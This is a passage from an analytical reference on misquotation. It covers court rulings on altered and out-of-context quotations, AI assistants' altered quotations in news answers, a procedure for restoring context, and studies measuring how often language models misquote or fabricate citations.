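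In *Wheeler v. Twenty-First Century Fox* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York reached the opposite conclusion. Rod Wheeler, a retired detective, said that Fox News had invented quotations from him in a story about the murder of Seth Rich, who worked for the Democratic National Committee. Fox answered that he had said substantially the same things on air, according to Courthouse News. Law&Crime reported that Judge George Daniels ruled the quotations "substantially correct" because, even if they were not entirely accurate, they would not have given readers a different impression from Wheeler's own version.

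This result follows from the question about gist and does not mean that Fox's story was right. Fox had retracted the story a week after publishing it, saying it had not received enough editorial scrutiny. A quotation can be faithful even when the person quoted was mistaken, so a checker has to verify the claim separately.

A Texas case shows why quotation marks matter. In a 2000 debate between candidates for sheriff, Conrado Cantu said that a person had to be "bicultural" to understand what was going on in local neighbourhoods. The Brownsville Herald began its report: "No Anglo can be sheriff of Cameron County, Conrado Cantu said". The newspaper put no quotation marks around the statement. In *Freedom Newspapers of Texas v. Cantu*, Brister (2005) ruled for the newspaper because there was no evidence of actual malice. He reasoned that a reasonable reader would have seen the statement as a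 paraphrase or interpretation, so Cantu could not prove it false merely by showing that he had not used those exact words. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained that Cantu might have been able to prove it false that way if readers had taken it for a direct quotation.

The newspaper's sentence would do badly on the first question if it appeared inside quotation marks. An Anglo could meet the requirement that a sheriff understand two cultures, whereas saying that no Anglo can be sheriff excludes people by ethnicity. A reporter may argue that Cantu was hinting at that exclusion, but the argument belongs in the reporter's own words.

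The questions therefore explain these decisions better than they predict them. Their answers clearly support the outcome in *Wheeler* and, allowing for the invented setting, in *Murphy*. In *Collins* the answers conflict, and two courts comparing the same pair of sentences disagreed. The outcome there depended partly on the sentence printed next to the misquotation. A checker should read the surrounding text before deciding what impression a changed word leaves, and should expect careful people to disagree about some cases.

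### Four altered quotations from AI assistants

The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the original wording of several quotations that chatbots altered. No court has ruled on the four below, so the verdicts are this reference's own. They cover only whether each change misleads readers about what the source meant. All four fail the stricter requirement to reproduce a written source exactly or mark any changes.

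#### The union leader's warning about pay

Asked about the refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that members who stood to lose up to £8,000 "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions ... without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, she gave the same figure but said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts ... with no mitigation".

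This change is arguably material. Calling the cuts "savage" accuses the employer of cruelty, while "drastic" describes only their size. Perplexity's wording makes the union leader sound businesslike rather than angry. "Mitigation" is also broader than "compensation". It could include phasing in the cuts or moving workers to other jobs, so the new wording may misstate what the union would accept.

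On the other hand, the new version keeps every fact that explains the strike: who would lose money, how much they might lose, and that Graham objected to the lack of anything to soften the loss. "Drastic" still conveys strong disapproval, and Graham probably wouldn't disown any position the new version gives her.

The user asked why the workers went on strike, and the change is not material to that answer. It would be material if the user had asked for the union's terms, because the difference between mitigation and compensation could then matter a great deal. The quotation is still altered, and the alteration was needless because the cited article contained the genuine sentence.

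#### Trudeau and the "stupid trade war"

ChatGPT reported that Justin Trudeau had called Donald Trump's measures a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada broadcasts in French, so either English version may be a translation, and judging the quotation conclusively would require a recording of what he said.

Both versions contain the same insult, aimed at the same target. If anything, the original is ruder, because calling something a stupid thing to do reflects badly on the person who did it. Others who followed the story, including the reporters whose wording ChatGPT probably picked up, understood him in much the same way.

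The best argument that the change was material comes from the user's question, "Is Trump starting a trade war?" By putting "trade war" inside the quotation, ChatGPT made the Canadian prime minister appear to answer yes. The wording the evaluator gives contains no such answer.

Whether the change is material depends on what else Trudeau said. If he called the dispute a trade war elsewhere in his remarks, ChatGPT combined two things he said, and the change is immaterial. If he avoided the term, the change is material, because the quotation has him taking a side on the point in question. The news reports make it more likely that he used the term, so the quotation is probably not a material misquotation. A checker who had only the evaluator's short sentence could not decide.

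#### The European Parliament on Türkiye

When asked whether Türkiye was in the European Union, Perplexity quoted a sentence saying that the country's strategic importance could not make up for its government's democratic backsliding, "and EU membership criteria remain unmet". The European Parliament's original sentence ended by saying that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".

One could defend the new ending as a fair inference, since a parliament that complains of democratic backsliding presumably thinks the country falls short of the criteria. A reader who wanted to know only whether Türkiye had joined would get the right answer from either version.

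But this is the rational-interpretation defence that the justices rejected in *Masson*. The original ending is a warning that the Parliament will not relax the rules for a useful ally, which fits the first half of the sentence. Readers of Perplexity's version would not learn that the Parliament had ruled out a bargain, and might even suppose that the two sides could still negotiate over the missing criteria.

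This is the clearest material misquotation of the four, even though it keeps more of the original wording than the quotation from Graham does. If the rest of the sentence is accurate, 17 of the 19 words in the English version of Perplexity's quotation match the source, compared with 7 of the 14 in the full quotation from Graham. A program that ranked the two by shared words would wrongly rate Perplexity's as more faithful.

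Perplexity also failed to attribute the sentence to the Parliament. Naming the speaker would have told readers whose position to look up, though it would not have corrected the ending.

#### The joke about a salute

Gemini was answering a French question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute at Donald Trump's inauguration rally. It quoted a satirical Radio France programme as saying "Très explicite, ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non". The broadcaster's transcript reads "Très explicite, c'était pas un « coucou nazi »". *Coucou* is a casual greeting, like "hi there".

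Gemini changed the tense and restored the *ne* that French speakers often drop in conversation. On their own, these changes are the kind of grammatical repairs that the justices in *Masson* accepted in reports of speech. Gemini also added "non, non" and removed the inner quotation marks around *coucou nazi*.

Those last two changes could matter because the line appears to be ironic, with the comedian mocking the idea that such an explicit gesture was a friendly wave. The inner quotation marks help show that the phrase is a joke. Without them, and with an emphatic "no, no" at the end, a reader might take the sentence as a serious denial.

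The altered quotation still contains "très explicite" and the absurd *coucou*, which provide most of the irony. Gemini also introduced it by saying that Musk had allegedly given the salute, so readers are unlikely to take the quotation as a serious denial. The changes are therefore not material, although Gemini had no excuse for adding words.

Translation could distort the quotation more than Gemini did. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union translate the phrase as "Nazi hello" in their version of the answer but as "Nazi salute" when they discuss the alteration. Readers can still take "It's not a Nazi hello" as a joke, but "it's not a Nazi salute" reads as a plain denial. An English answer that quoted only the second translation would probably reverse the comedian's meaning.

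The evaluator's more serious complaint was that Gemini presented satire as fact under Radio France's name. Correcting the quotation's wording would not have solved that problem, because readers also needed to know that the speaker was joking.

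## Judging cuts, splices and missing context

A quotation can use only the speaker's own words and still misrepresent the speaker. Checking for a verbatim match won't detect this, because the problem is what the quotation leaves out or what the writer has put next to it.

### The missing half of Eissler's answer

The sixth disputed passage in *Masson* concerns the meeting at which Jeffrey Masson lost his job at the Freud Archives. In Janet Malcolm's article, he recalls Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, urging him to keep quiet about it for Anna Freud's sake. Masson asks why he should. "Because it is the honorable thing to do," Eissler answers, and Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man."

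On the tape, Eissler's answer is longer. He adds that Masson will "save face", and that if he humbly accepts the decision, the archives might bring him back in a few years. Masson says only after this that Eissler had the wrong man.

The meaning of that last sentence depends on what comes before it. In print, it means that Masson is the wrong man to ask for honourable behaviour, while on the tape it also means that he is the wrong man to tempt with his reputation and his old job. The trial judge had treated the cut as an editorial decision that courts should leave alone, but the U.S. Supreme Court found the difference material and possibly defamatory.

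Malcolm's version has some basis. Eissler did appeal to honour, and Masson answered the plea for silence with an obscenity before Eissler mentioned honour or any reward. But in print, honour is the only reason Eissler gives when Masson asks why he should keep quiet, so Masson's refusal sounds like an admission that he isn't honourable. Malcolm also cut the obscenity and some of Eissler's reproaches, and the justices did not mention those cuts when they explained why the passage was false. An ellipsis would have shown readers that there was a cut, but not that the missing words held out the prospect of a job.

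Both juries that later heard the case found this passage false as cut, even though the second jury cleared Malcolm of fault.

### A preacher speaking as somebody else

In March 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* broadcast a report on wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, said that the television evangelist Frederick Price "boasts", and the programme cut to Price in the middle of a sermon: "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht." Price then listed a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars.

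Price had said all of this, but he was speaking as an imaginary man who was rich and spiritually unfulfilled. Seven weeks later ABC apologised on air for using the quotation out of context. Stossel said the programme's makers had thought Price was talking about himself. Price sued for libel.

The trial judge compared the possessions in the clip with Price's actual wealth, decided that the clip was substantially true, and dismissed the case. Price had a house worth $4.6 million, a Rolls-Royce and an $8,500 watch, and he travelled in his church's private jet.

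In *Price v. Stossel*, Schroeder (2010) rejected this comparison for the Ninth Circuit. Under *Masson*, a court must compare the meaning of the quotation as published with the meaning of the speaker's original words. Price said nothing about his own wealth in the sermon, but in the clip he appeared to be describing it. The clip therefore materially changed his meaning, regardless of how wealthy he was.

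The trial judge had relied on a case about a website that called a political candidate a "Dead Beat Dad" who owed his family thousands. That was the website owner's own accusation, so the court in that case tested it against facts the candidate had admitted. Someone who quotes a speaker also claims that the speaker said those words, and facts about the speaker's finances cannot confirm that. Schroeder thought the point especially important on television, where viewers see and hear the speaker say the words.

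ABC's best argument was that Price had talked about his own prosperity on other occasions. The programme could have broadcast one of those remarks instead. His other boasts might reduce the damage the clip did to his reputation, but they don't affect whether it quoted him faithfully.

The decision covers only falsity because ABC's lawyers had confined their argument to that issue, which meant the network did not yet have to hand over evidence about its intentions. Schroeder expressed no opinion on intent or damages. If Stossel's apology was accurate, the programme had made an honest mistake.

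A language model could easily make the same mistake if a search tool gave it only the paragraph about the mansion. A fact-checking program that looked up Price's assets would repeat the trial judge's error.

### Two remarks placed side by side

The New Zealand case *Eyre v. New Zealand Press Association* (1968) concerned a report of a speech by Dean Eyre, a government minister. The report quoted him as saying that, given the choice, he would drop "a basinful of bombs" on North Vietnam the next day. It left out his qualification that he meant only military targets. Three sentences later, it quoted him as saying "we are dealing with Oriental people. They are different from ourselves." Eyre had made the second remark only at the end of the meeting.

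Together, the quotations suggested that Eyre thought Asian people deserved to be bombed. The press association defended them as a fair report of a public meeting, because he had said both things. The court held that the selection was inaccurate and upheld an award of $15,000.

The report had two faults: it left out a qualification, and it put two unrelated remarks side by side. Readers assume neighbouring sentences are connected, so the remark about "Oriental people" looked like Eyre's reason for wanting to drop the bombs. The pair would have misled readers even if both quotations had been complete. A model can create the same kind of false connection when it collects the most striking lines from a long meeting into one paragraph. A phrase such as "at the end of the meeting" would help to separate the remarks.

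### The BBC's splice

A video editor can cut everything said between two remarks so that they run together. In October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed 12 seconds of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given before the riot at the Capitol. The law professor Jonathan Turley, a critic of the BBC's edit, sets the clip beside the original passages in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (2026).

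In the clip, Trump says he will walk to the Capitol with the crowd and continues without a break, "And we fight. We fight like hell". In the speech, he said they would walk there to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women", and the line about fighting came almost 55 minutes later. The clip also leaves out his statement that the crowd would march "peacefully and patriotically" to make their voices heard.

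The editing also changed the order of the words. Trump said "I'll be there with you" before he mentioned the Capitol, but the clip puts the promise afterwards. A transcript of the clip that marked every join with an ellipsis would still fail a check by a program that requires the parts of a shortened quotation to appear in their original order.

The BBC apologised for giving "the mistaken impression" that Trump had made a direct call for violence. Trump sued the BBC in Florida in December 2025 for $10 billion. He told reporters in March 2026 that the clip was AI-generated, but his lawyers have acknowledged that he used the words "fight like hell", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump denies January 6 remarks in BBC lawsuit*.

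On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the libel claim to continue and dismissed a separate claim about unfair business practices. Turley overstates the ruling by describing it as sending the BBC to trial. Kuntz had to decide only whether Trump had alleged enough for the case to go on. He did not rule on the merits, as the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed but tosses 1 claim* (2026) makes clear.

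According to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026), Kuntz rejected the BBC's argument that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over a documentary that had not aired there. He also found it plausible that the BBC had acted with actual malice. Although most of the ruling was not about what the clip meant, he commented on the edit when he discussed the malice claim. The BBC had called it "ordinary editing" to condense a 70-minute speech, but he thought it was "creating something different than what was stated in the speech".

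The BBC's formal answer to the complaint, filed on 1 December, raises again the dispute in *Price*. The BBC maintains that any implications of the clip, namely that the speech helped to incite the riot, "are true or substantially true" (Klasfeld, 2026, *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump’s Jan. 6 speech ‘accurate’*). That defence depends on the effect of the speech, whereas a comparison like Schroeder's would depend on what Trump told the crowd. A court in Florida must follow *Masson* but need not follow *Price*.

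The BBC also says that the documentary portrayed the speech accurately. This is a better argument, because it depends on how the quotation compares with its source. If the whole speech urged the crowd towards violence, the clip might be a fair condensation of its meaning. But the BBC's own apology and the speech's passage about marching peacefully make that hard to argue.

The case could end without a decision on the clip's meaning. On 3 December the BBC asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, accusing Trump of disobeying orders to provide evidence. His lawyers replied that they had no more relevant documents to produce, Mollman reports. As of 5 December the case was still pending.

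### A clip from the Senate and a lawyer's brief

*Dershowitz v. CNN* ended without a ruling that CNN's shortened quotation was faithful. In January 2020, Alan Dershowitz, a law professor defending Trump at his first impeachment trial, told the Senate that a quid pro quo, or exchange of favours, would be unlawful if the thing given in return was itself illegal. Later in the same answer, he said that if a president did something he believed would help him get elected in the public interest, "that cannot be the kind of quid pro quo that results in impeachment". CNN broadcast the later remark without the earlier one, and commentators on the network said his argument would excuse even crimes.

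In August 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld judgment for CNN because Dershowitz lacked evidence of actual malice. The ruling left open whether the clip changed his meaning. He had a respectable case that it did, because the missing sentence limits his argument to lawful acts. CNN could answer that the argument was startling even with that limit, since it would protect a president who used his lawful powers to get re-elected. But that does not justify telling viewers that he excused crimes.

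A cut can mislead without damaging anyone's reputation. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a judge ordered a Justice Department lawyer to file a document "forthwith", and the lawyer took 12 days. To defend the delay, she quoted an earlier decision that defined the word as immediately, or as soon as reasonable exertion allows. She left out the next sentence, which cited the Supreme Court's remark that "forthwith" usually means within 24 hours in matters of court practice. The Federal Circuit upheld a formal reprimand of the lawyer.

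The lawyer had quoted a complete sentence, and writers do not normally put an ellipsis after a quotation to show that the source continues. A checker who looked only for gaps inside her quotation would have found nothing wrong. The court was enforcing lawyers' duty not to mislead judges, so the ruling does not apply the *Masson* test, but it does concern how an omission affects the reader.

The outcome of each case is therefore a poor guide to whether the quotation was faithful. The table separates the courts' rulings on meaning from the other issues.

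| Case | What was missing | Ruling on meaning or accuracy | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Masson*, "He had the wrong man" | Eissler's appeals to self-interest | A jury could find the change material; two juries found the passage false | The second jury did not find knowledge or recklessness |
| *Price* | The imaginary speaker | The clip materially changed the meaning | The court left intent and damages open |
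| *Eyre* | A qualification, and the distance between two remarks | The report was inaccurate | The defence of fair reporting failed |
| *Trump* | Most of an hour of speech, including "peacefully" | None yet | The judge accepted jurisdiction and found the allegation of actual malice plausible |
| *Dershowitz* | A condition | The appeal did not turn on it | CNN won for lack of evidence of actual malice |
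| *Precision* | The next sentence | The omission was misleading | The court applied rules for lawyers, not libel law |

### Restoring the missing text

These cases suggest a procedure for checking a quotation whose words all match the source.

1. Find each piece of the quotation in the source and put back everything between the pieces.
2. Add the text before and after, until it is clear who is speaking, whether they mean it literally, and what words such as "it" and "that" refer to.
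3. Write down what a reader of the published quotation would think the speaker meant. Include the sentence that introduces the quotation and any others around it.
4. Write down what a reader of the restored passage would think.
5. Compare the two. If the published version would mislead the reader about what the speaker meant, it is a material misquotation.

The amount of context needed for the second step varies. In *Precision* the checker needs one more sentence, but in *Price* they have to go back to where the preacher introduces his imaginary man. A practical method is to keep widening the passage until the answer to step 4 stops changing. This can still miss a distant qualification, such as a note at the start of an essay saying it is satire, so the checker should also look at the title and opening.

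The third step includes the introduction because its wording can create or prevent the error. Stossel told viewers that Price "boasts", but the same clip would have been faithful if he had said that Price was imagining an unhappy rich man. Writers can often repair a misleading quotation by changing the introduction, without making the quotation longer.

Some omissions are especially likely to change the meaning. In the invented examples below, an engineer writes about a bridge, and a careless writer quotes her exactly.

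| What is lost | Source | Misleading use | What readers wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negation | "I do not think that the bridge is unsafe." | She warned that "the bridge is unsafe". | She considers it dangerous. |
| A condition | "If the bolts fail the test, we will close the bridge." | She announced: "we will close the bridge." | The closure is certain. |
| A hypothetical | "Suppose a manager thinks, 'I can ignore the cracks.'" | She admitted: "I can ignore the cracks." | She neglects her duties. |
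| Reported speech | "The contractor told me the cracks were harmless." | She found that "the cracks were harmless". | She reached that conclusion herself. |
| Irony | "Splendid work: three years late and already rusting." | She praised the "splendid work". | She admires the contractor. |

A program can flag words such as "not", "if", "suppose" and "told me" just outside the quotation for closer inspection. Irony is harder to detect because the source may contain no word that signals it. The engineer's sentence is easy to detect because its second half contradicts the first, but recognizing a dry remark may depend on what readers know about the speaker.

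Every quotation omits something, so the BBC was right that editing a long speech is ordinary. Readers who go on to the full text will always learn more, but the quotation is at fault only if they also have to correct what they thought the speaker meant. If the engineer gives four reasons for closing the bridge, a writer may quote one. The quotation misleads if it implies that she had no others and the others would change how readers understand her decision, as Eissler's other inducements did.

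### Detecting quotations used out of context

Software can easily restore the text around a quotation, but deciding whether that text changes the quotation's meaning is harder. Song, Song and colleagues tried to automate a version of this judgement for Korean news in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023). They called a headline quotation "contextomized" if it changed the meaning of the speaker's statement and "modified" if it changed only the wording.

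In one example, a financial expert said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not maintain its fiscal health. The headline quoted the expert as saying that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon, which turned a conditional warning into a prediction.

The researchers sampled articles from a collection of about 400,000. Two journalism students labelled the headlines after eight rounds of training. On 200 articles, their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The final set contained 814 contextomized quotations and 786 modified ones.

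Their program, QuoteCSE, turns each quotation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that quotations with similar meanings get similar lists. It learns from unlabelled articles by contrast. For each headline quotation, it treats the most similar quotation in the article as a match and another quotation from the same article as a mismatch. Training then reduces this quantity:

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

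Here hᵢ is the embedding of headline quotation i, hᵢ⁺ is the embedding of its match, and s measures the similarity of two embeddings. The sum runs over all the articles the program processes together, including article i, and hⱼ⁺ and hⱼ⁻ are the embeddings of the match and mismatch from article j. The constant τ controls how sharply the program separates similar embeddings from dissimilar ones. Lᵢ falls when the headline quotation moves closer to its match and further from everything else. The mismatch from the same article is the most useful, because it is on the same topic but makes a different point. Without such mismatches, the program's score fell from 0.77 to 0.674.

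That score is F1, which combines the share of flagged quotations that are contextomized with the share of contextomized quotations that the program flags. It comes from a small classifier that compares each headline quotation with the most similar one in the article. A version of the language model BERT trained directly on the labelled examples scored 0.754. If F1 is calculated for the contextomized class, a program that flagged every headline would score about 0.67 on such a balanced set, so QuoteCSE's 0.77 is modest.

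QuoteCSE often raised false alarms when a headline combined several remarks. One headline read "Prison-like conditions... Poor food", and the article contained both complaints in separate quotations. QuoteCSE compared the headline with only one of them and wrongly labeled the headline contextomized.

Song and colleagues excluded every headline quotation that appeared word for word in the article, because a string search could find it. This is a more serious limitation for judging exact quotations, since a string search cannot detect whether the headline removed a condition or an ironic context. Their results therefore do not show whether the program could catch a case like *Price*. The program also compares the headline with the article instead of the original speech, so it would miss a distortion that also appears in the article.

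*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) compares interpretations more directly. It introduces a dataset of public messages that fact-checkers have investigated, and records what readers are likely to conclude from each message and what the evidence supports, much like steps 3 and 4 of the procedure above. The dataset also labels how each message misleads, for example by omission or by presenting genuine content in the wrong context.

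Yi tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the claims with limited context. The models could often work out what readers would conclude, but they had much more trouble identifying how a message misled, particularly when it omitted or displaced information. This is expected when a model has not seen the missing material.

A quotation checker can avoid part of this difficulty by giving the model the restored passage along with the published quotation. Yi describes a related dataset, MM-Misleading (2026), in which Li and colleagues compare the interpretation a news preview supports with the one the full article supports. A preview can mislead by omitting part of an article, much as a quotation can by omitting part of a speech. But previews also include images and the publisher's own words, so accuracy on previews may not carry over to exact quotations.

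## How often language models misquote, and why

Researchers have counted misquotations in news answers, medical advice and interview studies. The results range from one test in which a model copied every quotation correctly to another in which a chatbot copied none correctly. Much of the difference comes from the task, the text the model was given and what the researchers counted as a failure.

### News answers in 2025

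In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible. Of the 2,709 answers they rated, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and the BBC and European Broadcasting Union report significant problems with the quotations in 12% of those. The rate was 20% for Gemini's 290 answers with quotations and 4% for Copilot's 190. The totals imply a combined rate of about one in ten for the 573 from ChatGPT and Perplexity.

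These rates are per answer rather than per quotation. A journalist gave one rating for all the quotations in an answer, so an answer with one bad quotation out of five could count the same as an answer with five bad ones. If each quotation had an independent 3% chance of a serious error, an answer with four quotations would have an 11% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97⁴), which is close to the rate the journalists found.

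The rates also cover only answers that contain quotations. Copilot quoted in 28% of its answers and Gemini in 43%. About 1% of all Copilot answers and 9% of all Gemini answers had significant quotation problems. Copilot's share is lower both because its quotations were more accurate and because it quoted less often.

The journalists checked whether the quoted words matched the source the assistant cited and whether the answer named the right speaker, so a genuine quotation with the wrong link could count as a failure. This matters most for Gemini, because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 15% of Copilot's.

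The default models at the time included GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. The BBC found significant accuracy problems in 31% of the 362 answers it collected in December 2024 and 25% of the 237 it collected in mid-2025. Those figures include factual errors as well as misquotations, so they don't show whether quotation improved.

### Medical answers with the source supplied

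Zhang and colleagues gave models a much better chance of quoting correctly in a September 2026 study. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions using four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Another model had written the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were known to be there. All fourteen received the same relevant sections and were told to answer in short prose and attach a short verbatim quotation to each clinical claim.

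The researchers then checked each answer in four stages.

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether a quotation accompanies each claim.
3. The program checks whether the quoted words appear in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses.
4. A model judge reads the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides whether the quotations support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

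Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims. Of these, 645 (98.0%) had at least one verbatim quotation, but the judge found full support for only 244 (37.1%).

All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations passed the word check, and 99.5% of them matched the guideline character for character. The 98.0% figure falls short of 100% because 2% of the claims had no quotation attached, not because the model copied inaccurately.

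Support was low because the quotations covered only part of what the sentences claimed. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. Of the 401 claims without full support, 347 added something the quotation did not contain, as this one did. Another 40 made a stronger recommendation than the quotation did, for example by turning "should" into "must".

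The guideline usually contained the missing evidence. When the judge searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, it found support for another 316 claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. Long sentences were part of the problem. The quotations fully supported 59.3% of claims shorter than 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. But GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length, so length does not explain the whole gap between them.

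The exact percentage also depends on the run and the judge. In two repeat runs, about 43% of Opus 5's claims were fully supported. The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it closely, scoring 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The quoted words about aspirin do appear in the guideline, so this is still not a misquotation. But a reader who checks them may then trust the whole sentence, including the part about the twelfth week.

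The word check alone gives a better measure of copying. For eleven of the fourteen models, between 94.5% and 100% of quotations passed it. The exceptions were GLM-4.7-Flash (78.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2%). The researchers describe their set-up as close to a best case, because real users also ask questions that the supplied documents cannot answer.

### Interview studies with opposite results

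In June 2026 Chen and Ou reported much lower rates for some models. They gave four models ten invented interviews in Traditional Chinese between teachers and the parents of children with special needs, and asked them to list the parents' concerns with a quotation for each. A program then searched the transcripts for the quotations, ignoring spaces and some differences between character forms.

| Model | Verbatim quotations | Rate |
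|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but did not say that the quotations had to be exact, so a model that tidied a parent's sentence was arguably following the instruction. The researchers therefore treat the rates as a sign of how each model interpreted the prompt.

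The rates are also imprecise because there were so few quotations. If the quotations were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 58% for Gemini and from about 83% to 99% for DeepSeek. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because several quotations came from each interview. The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is still too large to attribute to chance, but the order within each pair is unreliable.

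Two other studies reached different results on fabrication, even though they used the same interviews about parenting with parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and with professionals who support them. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) describes the first, in which Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot all the interviews at once and asked it to carry out every stage of an analysis. They counted eight quotations in the output from September 2024, of which seven were fabricated and one was altered.

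De Paoli, who defends research into using language models for such work, thought the test was badly designed. In December 2025 he gave GPT-4o one interview at a time, with a simple prompt for the first stage of the analysis, and it produced 273 quotations. He searched the transcripts for 21 of them and reported finding all 21 verbatim, though the model had shortened four.

His example of a shortened quotation is not verbatim. In the transcript, a professional complains that "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever", breaks off, and adds that this is a basic service "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", with no ellipsis. The complaint about childcare is still there, so the change is probably not material, but the new sentence is garbled and readers cannot tell that words were cut. If the other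 three shortened quotations are similar, only 17 of the 21 are verbatim.

Even so, De Paoli's result is far better than Copilot's. He found no fabricated quotations in a sample of 21, but a sample that small can't rule them out. If 13% of all the quotations were fabricated, a random sample of 21 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.87²¹).

Jowsey and colleagues also checked the article that human researchers had published about the interviews. Of its 60 quotations, three were altered and none were fabricated. Few studies of language models include a human comparison like this, and without one, readers can easily assume that people quote interviews perfectly.

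Checking a quotation's wording does not catch errors in how a model interprets it, as a third project shows. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse 167 interviews about diabetes care. They required a quotation for every summary point and ran a script to confirm that each one appeared in a transcript. The model still overgeneralised from genuine quotations, treating one person's remark as a description of the whole clinic. The researchers went back to the transcripts before relying on its summaries.

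### Court filings, religious answers and a book

Some widely cited figures come from work that did not measure misquotation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They looked up the more than 8,000 court case citations the models produced in legal databases, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number.

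The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so readers have more to check even when the rate is low.

Every quotation from a nonexistent case is fabricated, but a brief can cite such a case without quoting it. A brief can also misquote a real case, which this experiment did not count. One litigant, for example, attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the sentence. The rates of 1.23% and 6.57% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of false quotations in the same documents.

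Liu and colleagues also identified more than 1,000 real filings with fabricated citations, so the problem is common enough to burden courts. Its rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have drafted with AI.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in detecting false answers in Arabic. One part covers Islamic knowledge, where an answer can be correct on the main point and still misquote a verse or give it the wrong number. The labels show only whether an answer contains any hallucination, so a wrong date and a wrong verse count the same, and the share of false answers is not a misquotation rate. The questions in one of the contest's two source collections were also chosen because they reliably made models hallucinate. This helps test detectors, but it would exaggerate how often ordinary users meet errors.

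Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* shows how misquotations can survive a long editing process. Rosenbaum began the research before ChatGPT existed and interviewed many of his subjects himself. He later used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

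Five days after Rosenbaum's book came out in May 2026, the New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mullin also flagged a remark that the book attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, which she had never made. The newspaper published its story two days later. Rosenbaum has since replaced the Swisher quotation in a new edition, after confirming the wording with her.

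The total of 26 faulty quotations doesn't give an error rate either. Dividing it by the book's more than 400 citations gives less than 6.5%, but a citation may support a fact rather than a quotation, and a passage from an interview may have no citation. The total also includes only errors that remained after editors had removed the ones they noticed, so it doesn't measure how often the AI tools made mistakes in the first place.

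### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jowsey and colleagues, as reported by De Paoli | September 2024 | Fabricated quotations | 7 of 8 |
| BBC and European Broadcasting Union | May–June 2025 | Answers with significant quotation problems | 12% of 1,053 answers with quotations |
| Liu and colleagues | Models from late 2023 to late 2025 | Nonexistent or mismatched cases | 1.23% to about 25% of citations |
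| De Paoli | December 2025 | Quotations he could not trace | 0 of 21, with 4 shortened |
| Chen and Ou | June 2026 | Quotations that failed a word check | 5% to 59%, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | Quotations that failed a word check | 0% to 34%, depending on the model |
| Rosenbaum | 2026 | Faulty quotations in a published book | 26, with no total |

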